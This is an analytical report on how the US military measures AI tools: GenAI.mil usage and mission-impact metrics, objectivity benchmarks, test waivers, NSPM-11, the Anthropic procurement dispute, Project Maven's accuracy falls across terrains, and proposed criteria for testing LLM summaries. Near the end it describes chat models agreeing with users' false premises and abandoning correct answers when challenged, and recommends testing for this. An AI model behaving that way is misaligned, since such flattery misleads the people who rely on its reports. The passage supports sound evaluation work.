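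People may also use a tool because their superiors want them to. Michael has encouraged staff to use GenAI.mil, according to Hale. Under the Department of War's strategy, military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding, so a commander who wants to keep an exercise has a reason to include AI whether or not it helps. These pressures make usage numbers weaker evidence of quality, though they may be sensible ways to get people to try something new.

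A platform-wide total also mixes different kinds of work. The Department expects ChatGPT to help with documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that staff could use it for repetitive chores such as travel forms. If ChatGPT handled travel forms well but logistics plans badly, the total number of users might not change.

### Mission impact

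"Mission impact" is the most promising of the measures because it comes closest to what operational testers mean by effectiveness. Under the strategy, usage and mission impact will also be the main factors in deciding which AI projects get money and which ones end. But Hegseth did not say what counts as impact, and a project could look excellent or terrible depending on the definition.

The brigade saves 2 hours and 40 minutes a day, or more than 13 hours for each unit it misses. That trade-off is good if the missed unit calls to complain and gets its fuel an hour late, but terrible if its vehicles stop during a battle. CDAO would judge the tool a clear success if it defined impact as staff hours saved, but might judge it a failure if it counted how often units ran short of fuel.

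Most of the benefits officials have described are time savings. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) says that a CDAO team is streamlining work for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. Time savings are real and fairly easy to count, but they go to the person using the tool, while the harm from a mistake often falls on someone else. If a report to Congress written with GenAI.mil contains a wrong figure, it misleads the committee that relies on it, and the official who saved an afternoon may never find out.

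*Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (Robles, 2026) reports on a lawsuit in which a company accuses the Army of using AI inappropriately when it awarded a contract. The accusation may be wrong. If it is right, the hours evaluators saved would have counted in the tool's favour, but usage statistics would not have shown the harm from a bad choice.

Errors can easily cancel out time savings spread over many people. If one in 100 of GenAI.mil's 2 million weekly users makes a mistake that takes 20 hours to fix, the repairs take 400,000 hours, more than the 333,000 hours that all users together save at ten minutes each. Nobody can tell whether the platform saves time overall without measuring mistakes as carefully as time saved.

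A proper measure of impact also needs a comparison. If units run short of fuel less often this year, the reason could be AI, a new pipeline or an easier exercise. CDAO could give the tool to a randomly chosen half of a group of similar brigades and compare shortages in the two halves after three months. Hegseth ordered the office to set criteria for "robust experimentation", which could well include trials like this. A trial of GenAI.mil as a whole is harder to run because the Department planned from the start to open it to more than 3 million people, but the Department could still stagger the release of each new feature.

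Such trials would make the policy of fielding first much stronger. They would measure real work by ordinary users, which most laboratory tests don't, and could produce a result in months. CDAO would also have to choose the outcome and the threshold before the data came in. The best version of this view therefore still needs success criteria, applied during use instead of before it.

### Can anyone measure objectivity?

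The last of Hegseth's criteria is "model objectivity". He gave CDAO 90 days, until 9 April 2026, to establish benchmarks for it, and made it another primary criterion for buying models. The strategy explains the term only by saying that the Department must not use models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers.

A model could be politically neutral and still omit one fuel request in 200, because political neutrality has no bearing on compiling a fuel list. Truthfulness is more relevant to military work, since an analyst, for example, needs a model that flags conflicts between reports. Still, a general truthfulness score on history or science questions would be only weak evidence of how truthful the model is when working with intercepted messages or maintenance logs.

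The Department was still looking for ways to evaluate models more than five weeks after the April deadline. Jamison (2026) reported in *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* that the Department had asked companies to propose government-defined benchmarks and an evaluation harness, software that runs tests on a model and records the scores. The request does not prove that the objectivity benchmarks were late, because it covered evaluation more broadly.

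*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October in which John Tenaglia, who directs the Department's pricing and contracting policy, gives guidance on writing objectivity into contracts. The memo implements a 2025 executive order with two principles for large language models. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it does not slant its answers towards a political doctrine, and that developers do not deliberately build partisan judgements into it unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

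Tenaglia wrote that compliance is mandatory and attached three templates. In one, the office that needs the model records how much information it wants from the vendor. The other two contain standard instructions to vendors on which documents to submit, and clauses for the final contract. Each part of the Department can adapt the wording to the risk of a purchase.

The documents come from a memo that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, sent to federal agencies. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), agencies must ask for at least four things:

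- a policy on acceptable use
- a card describing the model, the system or the data
- tutorials or other help for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency may also ask for the results of the vendor's bias tests and for benchmark scores, such as accuracy on ambiguous questions compared with straightforward ones. OMB sets no passing score for any of these, and Harper reports none in the Pentagon's guidance. Buyers therefore have to decide for themselves whether a model complies, and two of them could reach opposite conclusions from the same documents.

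OMB recognises that the principles matter more for some uses than others. Its memo gives the example of a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for which truth-seeking is likely to matter more than neutrality. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other organisations called the requirements ill-defined and asked the government to drop them from its standard terms for civilian AI contracts.

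In a hypothetical measurable version, testers might ask a model 1,000 pairs of questions that differ only in which political party they mention. The model would pass if it answered one question and refused the other in no more than 20 pairs. People would argue about the limit and the choice of questions, but they could agree on whether a model had passed. By early December 2026, the Department had not publicly set such a criterion.

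### The board that can waive tests

Hegseth's strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that slow fielding, along with authorities to operate, contracting and hiring rules. To clear them, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering runs a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

This limit means the board cannot waive Congress's demand for a framework to assess AI models, or the parts of the operational test director's authority that come from law. It also cannot abolish the AI Futures Steering Committee, through which senior officials will set policy on evaluating AI, because the same defence act requires it, according to Basumallik and colleagues. Presumably, the board cannot overrule a presidential order either.

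The board can waive many of the rules that protect tests of task-specific models. For example, a Department manual requires the missile-launcher detector to be tested on images its developers have never seen, and the board could probably waive that requirement. The board has much less to waive for a general-purpose model, because the manual doesn't cover generative AI and the Responsible AI Toolkit is voluntary. It may therefore weaken testing most for task-specific models, which the Department tests best.

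Some waivers would be sensible. If the Army has already tested a detector in desert conditions, the Marine Corps should not have to repeat the test just to complete the paperwork. But the strategy doesn't require the board to explain a waiver, limit how long it lasts or say what evidence will replace the missing test. The same Under Secretary also supervises CDAO, which has to deliver AI quickly, and the office that oversees developmental testing. An official with all three jobs will find it hard to be equally strict about each.

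Outsiders may not learn what the board decides. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the renamed CDAO had removed all but two leadership posts from its public website. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directed Maven. A unit that had a problem with a metric or a waived test might not know whom to ask.

### Assurance in the President's memorandum

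President Trump gave assurance a more prominent place in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rests on four pillars, namely adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under the third, the armed forces and intelligence agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and back this up with rigorous testing. The memorandum defines each word:

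- **Reliability** is a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- **Robustness** is its ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended operating conditions.
- **Steerability** is people's ability to shape its internal behaviour towards a given set of objectives.
- **Controllability** is their ability to monitor what it does and correct it when necessary.

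The definition of reliability refers to a stated requirement and stated conditions, which supports the case for defining the task. Robustness also requires someone to have stated the intended operating conditions. Testers could examine controllability with less information, for instance by checking whether operators can stop an agent halfway through a job.

None of the four definitions includes a threshold. The memorandum instead gave the Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI to two White House officials. The Secretary had to act through the director of the National Security Agency, which specialises in electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, so the methods may focus more on whether a system resists attack than on how well it does its job. The memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate",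 so the lack of a public document would not show that the Secretary and the Director missed the deadline. It also calls for a computing resources plan, which should include a test range for national security uses of AI.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. That fairly describes the memorandum's emphasis, since it calls for the most advanced models "without delay". But the memorandum doesn't give adoption priority over assurance, and its testing duty could have real force. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicts that all four pillars will become contract requirements. A contract that required reliability would have to state what the model must do reliably.

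The memorandum also shows how to control exceptions. It tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but lets them grant waivers for important needs. Each waiver lasts at most a year, and the head of the agency must report it to the White House in writing within 30 days. Hegseth could apply the same two conditions to testing waivers, and this would slow fielding very little.

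### Who sets the limits of use

Hegseth's strategy also calls for models free from company policies "that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused such terms. The company objected to mass surveillance of Americans and to weapons that attack without human intervention, according to Vincent (2026) in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*. Hegseth then designated it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

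The Department and Anthropic disagree about who should set the limits of a model's intended use, and each has a serious argument. The Department holds that the law and the chain of command should set them, because commanders answer for how they use force and a supplier that can forbid a use might do so during an operation. NSPM-11 accordingly directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block a system on which personnel depend. Anthropic holds that the maker of a model may refuse to supply it for certain purposes, even legal ones. Seventeen former officials who support its case argue that the Department has not explained why it needs mass domestic surveillance or how it could lawfully conduct it.

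The courts have disagreed too. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in August 2026 and found the Department's actions retaliatory. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation two to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In November, Morse wrote that the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

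Meanwhile, the Department has been replacing Claude, which it had used in the Iran campaign. Vincent (2026) reported on the plan in September in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Evidence that Claude did a particular job well does not carry over to its successor, so each unit that relied on such evidence has to collect new evidence for the replacement.

Neither position supplies a success criterion. "Any lawful use" defines what the contract permits, but it doesn't help a tester choose the questions, the conditions or the pass mark. A company's restrictions can be somewhat more informative. If a developer excludes a use because it doubts that its model is reliable enough, testers should treat that as a warning and investigate. OMB already directs agencies to ask for each vendor's acceptable use policy, so the Department can see these restrictions even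 if it refuses to be bound by them.

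## Do fixed metrics predict how task-specific models perform in the field?

Evidence about a task-specific model may not carry over from a desert to a forest, just as evidence about Claude does not carry over to its replacement. A defined task allows a defined metric, but having that metric does not show that the model is well tested. Project Maven is a good example to examine because its models have been used to detect much the same objects in very different places.

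### Maven against human analysts

The best-known result comes from evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. As of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry call these the most recent publicly available test data.

*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the figures to Bloomberg. They probably come from a magazine article by Bloomberg's Katrina Manson. She told Tech Policy Press in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that she visited the Corps in about 2023 and saw an unclassified demonstration. The 60% may therefore describe software that is now about three years old.

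It is also unclear what the 60% measures. Kane and Chaudhry write of "objects", while the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, writes that Maven could identify a tank about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow. "Identify" could mean naming a vehicle that someone has already found, or finding a tank somewhere in a large image, which is much harder. None of these accounts gives the number of images, the type of camera or the rate of false alarms. They also don't give the analysts' score for snow, which may also have been lower.

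The gap of 24 percentage points between Maven and the analysts is probably not due to chance, since so large a gap would be unlikely even if each had seen only 50 images. The choice of images matters more, because a different set could have changed both scores substantially.

Maven can still be useful with a lower score per image than analysts, because it can search many more images. Suppose 10,000 satellite images contain 100 tanks, and analysts have time to check 1,000 images picked at random. They would see about ten tanks and identify eight. A model that checked all 10,000 images would identify 60, although someone would still have to check its alerts. Maven's developers made a similar argument to Manson, who told The Wire China that they thought the ideal use was to search areas too large for any person and have people verify what the software found.

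Newer figures mostly measure speed. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000, and says performance has improved dramatically since. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day* reports that by November 2025, Maven's vision models were detecting objects nearly five times faster than before and had made billions of detections. These figures don't show what share of the detections were right, and at a billion detections, an error rate of 1% would mean 10 million mistakes.

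### From the desert to the jungle and the snow

*Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that the success rate of Maven's models dropped from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

The models had even more trouble in Ukraine. When Russia invaded in February 2022, they could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no help in judging whether a strike had worked. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

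In these comparisons, the terrain, the weather, the targets and probably the cameras all changed together, so nobody can say how much each affected the results. *A Search and Detection Autonomous Drone System* (2022), a civilian study of drones that look for missing people, isolated one change by testing two image-recognition networks on pictures with and without digitally added falling snow.

| Network | Accuracy without falling snow | Accuracy with falling snow |
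|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | 73.1% | 58.2% |
| ResNet, a deeper design | 94.3% | 89.7% |

ResNet performed much better, losing fewer than five percentage points of accuracy, but its error rate still almost doubled, from 5.7% to 10.3%. A commander who read only the accuracy column could easily miss that. Computer-generated snowflakes are also milder than real winter conditions, in which snow covers vehicles, hides tracks and changes the light.

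### Confidently wrong about missiles

In another case, the Air Force tested an experimental program that had learned to recognise a single surface-to-surface missile from a sensor at an oblique angle. When the program had to recognise several missiles using data from a different sensor, almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time, Major General Daniel Simpson said in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

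The 90% in that headline was the program's estimate of how likely it was to be right, not an earlier test score. Simpson said the program had performed well under the original conditions but gave no figure, so it is unclear how far its performance fell.

Simpson was rightly more worried by the false confidence than by the low accuracy. Many units would like to save time by having analysts check only the detections that a model marks as doubtful. If this program gave each of 100 detections a confidence score of 90%, a unit would expect about ten errors but get 75, most of which could go unchecked. Confidence scores need testing in new conditions as much as the detections do.

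### Why a good test score does not travel

Developers often take training and test images from one large collection. The test images are new to the model, but they come from the same places, seasons and cameras as the training images, so a high score is good evidence only of how the model will perform on similar images.

A model's overall accuracy is an average over the conditions in the test:

overall accuracy = sum of (share of images in each condition × accuracy in that condition)

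Suppose a tank detector is right on 80% of desert images and 30% of snow images. (These numbers are invented.) If 95% of the test images show desert, it scores 77.5%:

(0.95 × 80%) + (0.05 × 30%) = 77.5%

If the Army then sends it to a country where 80% of images show snow, it scores 40%:

(0.20 × 80%) + (0.80 × 30%) = 40%

The model has not changed. Testing it on another 10,000 images with the same mix would make the 77.5% estimate more precise but would not move it closer to 40%.

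If testers had recorded a separate score for snow, they could have calculated the 40% before anyone deployed the detector. That is a strong reason to report results by condition, though doing so doesn't help with things that were never in the test, such as tanks without turrets.

A model also may not learn what its developers think they are teaching it. If nearly every vehicle in a set of desert training images is a dark shape on pale ground, a model can do well by detecting that pattern. It would then pass a test on held-back desert images but fail in a forest.

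Armed forces have plenty of some kinds of image and hardly any of others. A company building driverless cars can photograph pedestrians from every angle, but the Air Force cannot do that with Chinese or Russian missiles. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Maven's team first asked service members to volunteer as labellers, but some became so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images.

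Preparing early helps but has not solved the problem. In 2023 the military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and it later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson still found that accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be". On a boat with one camera, a single drop of sea spray could interrupt the tracking.

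Even an independent test dataset doesn't solve this if it also contains only desert images. The score will be accurate for those images but will still be a poor predictor of how the system performs in Ukraine.

### Correct detections and bad outcomes

A model can also do well on its metric while the mission goes wrong. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends killed beside him were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, a metric that counts vehicles would still record a success, because Maven correctly detected a vehicle.

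Shabibi also analysed Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. Harm increased after the military introduced Maven, but this is weak evidence that Maven was the cause, because the number of strikes that used its algorithms is classified and the fighting may have changed for other reasons. Because of the same secrecy, outsiders can't confirm the claim that better recognition saves lives.

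The accuracy a unit needs also varies from place to place. People in the military have argued to Manson that they could accept more errors at sea, where civilian ships would have had time to leave a declared war zone, than in a city (Bateman and Manson 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). That seems reasonable if the civilian ships really have left. A threshold set for one theatre may therefore be far too loose for another, even if the model's score stays the same.

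### A defined task without a defined requirement

Some narrow programmes began without adequate metrics. Maven's job was tightly defined from the start, but its team struggled to work out how to test an algorithm's accuracy, partly because nobody had measured how well people did the same job.

It is hard to say how common this is. The Department's count of 378 AI use cases, which GAO relayed, doesn't show how many had a testable requirement. CSIS cites a more telling GAO finding from April 2025, that the Department had not specified concrete goals for its effort to connect sensors and commanders across the services, or tracked progress towards them. Maven is now a core component of that effort.

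*Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a set of slides by the Department's CDAO on its work with AI programmes, warns teams that "your starting metrics will not be the correct metrics for the system". It adds that they will almost certainly divide their data between training and testing wrongly the first time, and should save some for later. It lists inexperienced testers and a lack of tools for operationally realistic conditions among the main problems.

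This advice partly conflicts with fixing thresholds in advance. The sensible compromise is to revise metrics between tests, but never after seeing the results they are meant to judge. The saved data matter because a team can no longer treat a test set as independent once it has used that set to rethink its metrics.

### Failures that people can see and correct

Supporters of narrow models can reasonably reply that Maven's failures in the Philippines and Ukraine were easy to recognize because everyone agreed on what it was supposed to do. A defined task makes failures visible, so engineers can fix them.

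Maven's first deployment supports them. In December 2017, its algorithms analyzed video from a small drone in the Middle East and correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time. The team updated the software six times in about eight days, and accuracy rose to around 80%, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, explained that the location had more scrub, fewer buildings and different animals than the training video.

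Manson's account of Somalia, where Maven arrived the same month, is much less favorable. Kraus (2026) recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. It was sometimes useful later, and once spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. The two accounts may describe different sites and measures. The 80% figure also came from a team eager to show an early win, and it applied to the place where they had just spent a week adjusting the software.

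Ukraine is the stronger example. The Americans gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. Scores began to recover. By May 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, and on its busiest day it passed 267. This suggests that people who could check the results found them worth using, though it doesn't measure accuracy.

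Luke Cropsey, an Air Force officer responsible for the service's future "battle network", says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that when AI has a narrow use, people have a fairly good intuition of what the results should look like, so they can check them.

The reply is right, but analysts may not notice a tank that the model missed, and repairs take time and data. A column of tanks on an open road provided excellent training images, and a better-hidden army would have provided fewer. Manson points out that the algorithms are least likely to suit the terrain in the opening days of a war, when speed matters most.

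A unit can detect a collapse with only a few images. Suppose a detector found 80% of tanks at home, and on arrival in a new theatre a unit tries it on 30 images of different tanks that analysts have already confirmed. The unit decides beforehand to stop relying on the detector if it finds 15 or fewer. If the detector's true rate has fallen to 30%, the unit will catch the fall more than 99% of the time. If the rate is still 80%, the unit will reject the detector by mistake only about once in 4,000 tries. Thirty images are too few to tell whether the rate is 80% or 75%, but the falls in the Philippines and Ukraine were far larger.

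Much of the narrow approach's advantage is therefore that its tests are easy to repeat, because people can agree on what a tank is and count how many the model found. A unit loses that advantage if it relies on an old score instead of repeating the test. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody, inside or outside the programme, can say how many of Maven's identifications in the 2026 Iran campaign were correct.

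## Can a general-purpose model be given a testable requirement?

A summary or a draft order is harder to score than tank detection, where people can agree on what a tank is and count how many the model found. The US military has not yet given its testers a procedure for judging such text. Paragraph 1.1.b of the Department of Defense's operational test manual for AI excludes "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. Developers use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, to teach chat models which answers people prefer. The exclusion therefore probably covers a model such as Gemini both because it is generative AI and because it was trained with reinforcement learning.

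The exclusion applies only to this manual. A programme that buys a language model still has to follow the general instruction on operational testing, but its testers must work out for themselves how to test the AI.

The guidance on developmental testing offers little help. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook leaves generative AI to future releases and describes testing it as "still in its infancy". *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025) lists generative AI among the planned additions to a second edition and invites testers to help. Jordan and Sparrow work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that supports the Pentagon.

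Neither document seems to have changed by early December 2026, although the evidence is patchy:

- In July 2026, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, its official list of manuals, still showed the original date for the operational test manual and no amendments.
- DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which the Defense Acquisition University keeps, has entries up to April 2026 and lists only the first edition of the guidebook. It also omits the September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, so a missing entry there doesn't prove much.
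- The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, an undated web page that was still online in May 2026, refers readers to the guidebook because formally approved policy is "not yet available".
- GAO's October 2026 history of the Department's responsible AI guidance ends with the January strategy.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March, promises to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals, but its introduction sets no deadline.

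The Department could have issued interim advice on one common use, such as summarising reports, while more than 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil. There is still a reasonable case for delaying a binding manual, since one written too early could force every programme to use a bad method.

### Where the ordinary procedure breaks down

Accuracy, precision and recall all depend on marking each answer right or wrong. That works for "launcher" or "no launcher", but ten good officers would write ten different summaries of the same report. Counting how many words a model's summary shares with an expert's is an unreliable way to score it. If the expert writes "The bridge is not passable for tanks", a model that writes "The bridge is passable for tanks" gets a high score for the opposite meaning, and one that correctly writes "Armour cannot cross there" scores zero.

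The operating envelope is just as hard to define, because language has no obvious equivalent of an aircraft's speed or altitude. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) lists factors that could affect a large language model (LLM). Eighteen of them concern documents alone, including file type, scan quality, the number of columns, and whether bold text carries meaning. If each had only two settings, there would be 2^18, or 262,144, kinds of document to test, even without varying the user or the question. O'Brien, a former chief evaluator at the Army Evaluation Center, accepts that testing them all is infeasible and tells evaluators to choose the factors that matter most to the mission.

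Testers also cannot easily show that their test data are new to the model. The manual's independent test dataset must share no examples with the training data, but a commercial model's training data may be secret and are too vast to check by hand. Any overlap, known as contamination, would inflate the score. O'Brien recommends that evaluators write their own questions. Using a classified report written after the model was trained is better still, because the report can't be in the training data.

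The National Institute of Standards and Technology is trying to provide unseen test data centrally. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the institute's AI Technology Evaluation will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. This could spare many buyers from writing general questions, but the Army would still need to use its own reports to test how well a model summarizes them.

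Small changes in wording can cause errors too. Image detectors can also react to tiny changes in their input, but with a general-purpose model such changes are routine, because every officer phrases a request differently. O'Brien suggests testing pairs of prompts that differ only in a typing error or in the direction of the question. Research from 2023 found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" could fail when asked about B. For example, it might correctly name the brigade a certain colonel commands but fail to name the colonel when asked who commands that brigade. Newer models may have overcome this problem, and a set of paired questions would quickly show whether they have.

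Success at one task is weak evidence of success at another. According to the guidebook, ChatGPT's ability to write computer programs somewhat surprised its developers. Testers may therefore have to find out which other tasks a model can do reliably, as well as how well it does the one they specified. O'Brien proposes breaking each job into mental steps, such as recalling a fact, comparing two accounts and making a judgement, and testing them separately. A model might quote a missile's range correctly every time but go wrong when two reports disagree about it.

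The Department already has a partial precedent for testing without an answer key. Some models sort unlabelled data into groups, for example by finding radio signals that resemble each other. The guidebook advises testers to get the right grouping for a small sample where possible, then check that a little random noise does not change the groups. Both methods also work for language, where experts can work through a small set of cases and testers can check that trivial changes don't affect the results.

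### Turning "summarise this report" into criteria

Suppose an intelligence officer gives a model a 12-page report on an enemy brigade and asks for a one-page summary for the commander. A requirement that the model "produces good summaries" is too vague to test.

Testers can make progress by dividing the summary into pieces small enough to mark. Before anyone sees the model's output, experts read the report and list the 20 facts that the commander must know. They then split the summary into separate claims and check each one against the report. The summary makes 18 claims. The report supports 16 of them, and together they cover 15 of the 20 critical facts. (The extra supported claim is about the weather, which is not on the list.)

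support = supported claims ÷ all claims = 16 ÷ 18 = 89%

coverage = critical facts covered ÷ all critical facts = 15 ÷ 20 = 75%

Support resembles precision because it falls when the model adds things that aren't in the report, while coverage resembles recall because it falls when the model leaves things out. Support measures only whether the summary is faithful to the report, so a claim can count as supported even if the report is wrong.

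A model that copied out all 12 pages would score 100% on both measures, so the criteria must also limit the length of its output.

Experts also need rules for doubtful cases. If the report states that the brigade "will probably move on Tuesday" and the summary drops "probably", some experts would accept the claim and others wouldn't. The missing word could change a commander's decision about whether to lay an ambush, so the rule should probably count the claim as unsupported.

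### The wrong side of the river

One of the two unsupported claims is that engineers built a bridge in 1987, although the report gives no date. The other is that the brigade's fuel depot is east of the river, when the report places it to the west. Both errors reduce the support score equally, but only the second could lead to a missile strike on the wrong village.

A different model's summary of the same report might look worse on both averages and still be safer:

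| | First summary | Second summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the report supports | 16 of 18 (89%) | 14 of 18 (78%) |
| Critical facts covered | 15 of 20 (75%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Location of the fuel depot | Wrong side of the river | Correct |
| Worst unsupported claim | The depot's location | The age of a bridge |

The second summary leaves out more, which could also cause harm. But a commander who notices that something is missing can ask about it, whereas a confident statement about the depot gives no reason to ask.

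Serious errors in summaries need their own limit, because even if an average score gives them more weight, enough good summaries can still offset a dangerous one. The FAA similarly sets stricter limits for failures that could destroy an aircraft. The Army might define a serious error as a wrong location, time or unit, or an omitted "not", and require that no more than 1% of summaries contain one.

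That limit determines how much testing the Army has to do. By the calculation used for the launcher detector, testers would need 299 summaries without a critical error to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. If two experts each spend half an hour on every summary, the work takes 299 hours in total. At a rate of 1%, a unit that produces ten summaries a day could still get a critical error every ten days on average. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the experts would have to mark 2,995 summaries, which would take about 3,000 hours.

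Averages across many reports can mislead in a similar way. A mean support score of 95% could come from 100 summaries that each score 95%, or from 90 perfect ones and ten in which half the claims are unsupported. A better requirement sets a minimum score for each summary and states how many may fall below it.

The claims in one summary are not independent trials, either. A badly scanned page could cause six errors at once, so 20 reports with 18 claims each provide much less evidence than 360 separate claims would. Reports summarized in the same conversation may also not be independent, because, as O'Brien points out, a chat model can carry information over from earlier in a conversation. Testers should start a fresh conversation for each report.

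### When the right answer is "not stated"

The commander's summary form has a heading for air defences, but some reports don't mention them. In those cases, the correct entry is "not stated". A model may instead fill the space with something plausible, such as the missiles that a brigade of this type usually has.

To measure this, testers could choose 50 reports that don't mention air defences and 50 that do. Suppose the model invents an entry for three of the first 50 and writes "not stated" for five of the others.

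invented entries = 3 ÷ 50 = 6%

needless abstentions = 5 ÷ 50 = 10%

The criterion has to limit both rates, because a model that always wrote "not stated" would never invent anything. Fifty reports also give only a rough estimate, since with three inventions in 50, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

O'Brien recommends including test requests that contain a mistake. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like being agreed with, so a model may accept whatever the user tells it. For example, an officer might ask for "a summary of the brigade's retreat" when the report describes an advance. A good answer corrects the officer. Testers would miss a model's tendency to agree if they used only requests without mistakes.

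A tool that searches a store of reports before answering needs further tests, because it can accurately summarise the wrong document. O'Brien suggests adding distractors, such as an order that a later one has replaced or a report about another unit with a similar name. If two current reports disagree about the depot's location, the summary should mention both locations.

### Running the same report ten times

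Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a different summary each time. O'Brien argues that this variation is harmless if every version is acceptable, although some users want identical output every time. Variation becomes a problem when a model switches between acceptable and unacceptable answers.

A test that has a model summarize each report only once can't show whether the model fails on particular reports or at random. Suppose two models each produce an unacceptable summary 10% of the time. One always fails on the same tenth of reports, perhaps those with scanned tables, while the other fails at random. Both would score about 90% in a single run, but having them summarize each report ten times would reveal the difference.

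The difference matters because the remedies differ. With the model that fails at random, an officer could run each report three times and compare the results. At least two of the three summaries would be unacceptable only 2.8% of the time:

(3 × 0.1² × 0.9) + 0.1³ = 0.028

The model that always fails on scanned tables would fail in all three runs, and their agreement would make a wrong location look more reliable. Keeping scanned tables out of the tool is the better remedy. Consistency is worth measuring, but a high consistency score is not evidence that the answers are correct.

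The wording of the request should be tested the same way. Testers could collect five ways real officers ask for a summary and require the model to meet its thresholds with the wording that gives the worst results, since nobody can make every officer use the best one. They could also reply "Are you sure?" to a correct summary. O'Brien cites 2023 research in which such challenges led models to abandon correct answers.

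Put together, the requirement might look like this:

| Quality | Invented criterion |
|---|---|
| Length | No summary exceeds 400 words |
| Support | At least 95% of claims in 19 of every 20 summaries |
| Coverage | At least 90% of critical facts in 19 of every 20 summaries |
| Severity | Critical errors in fewer than 1% of summaries, with 95% confidence |
| Abstention | Invented entries under no more than 2% of headings on which the report has no information, and "not stated" under no more than 5% of the others |
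| Consistency | Over ten runs, no more than 1 report in 50 produces both acceptable and unacceptable summaries |

The requirement should also state the test conditions. In this example, the test might use typed English reports on ground forces, 5 to 15 pages long and without maps, with ordinary intelligence officers making requests to one named version of the model. The summary with the misplaced depot would miss the thresholds for support and coverage and count as a critical error.

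Like the launcher detector's requirement, this one has measures, thresholds and conditions. It is longer because a summary can go wrong in more ways than a detection can, and it costs more to test because somebody has to read every summary.

### Who marks the summaries

Most of these criteria require someone to judge whether a claim is supported or a summary is acceptable. O'Brien recommends a jury of subject-matter experts for tasks such as summarising, reasoning and resolving ambiguity. She points to two 2025 studies of AI and news as templates, one by the BBC and one in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. Both published their questions and scoring methods, so testers could adapt them with little change.

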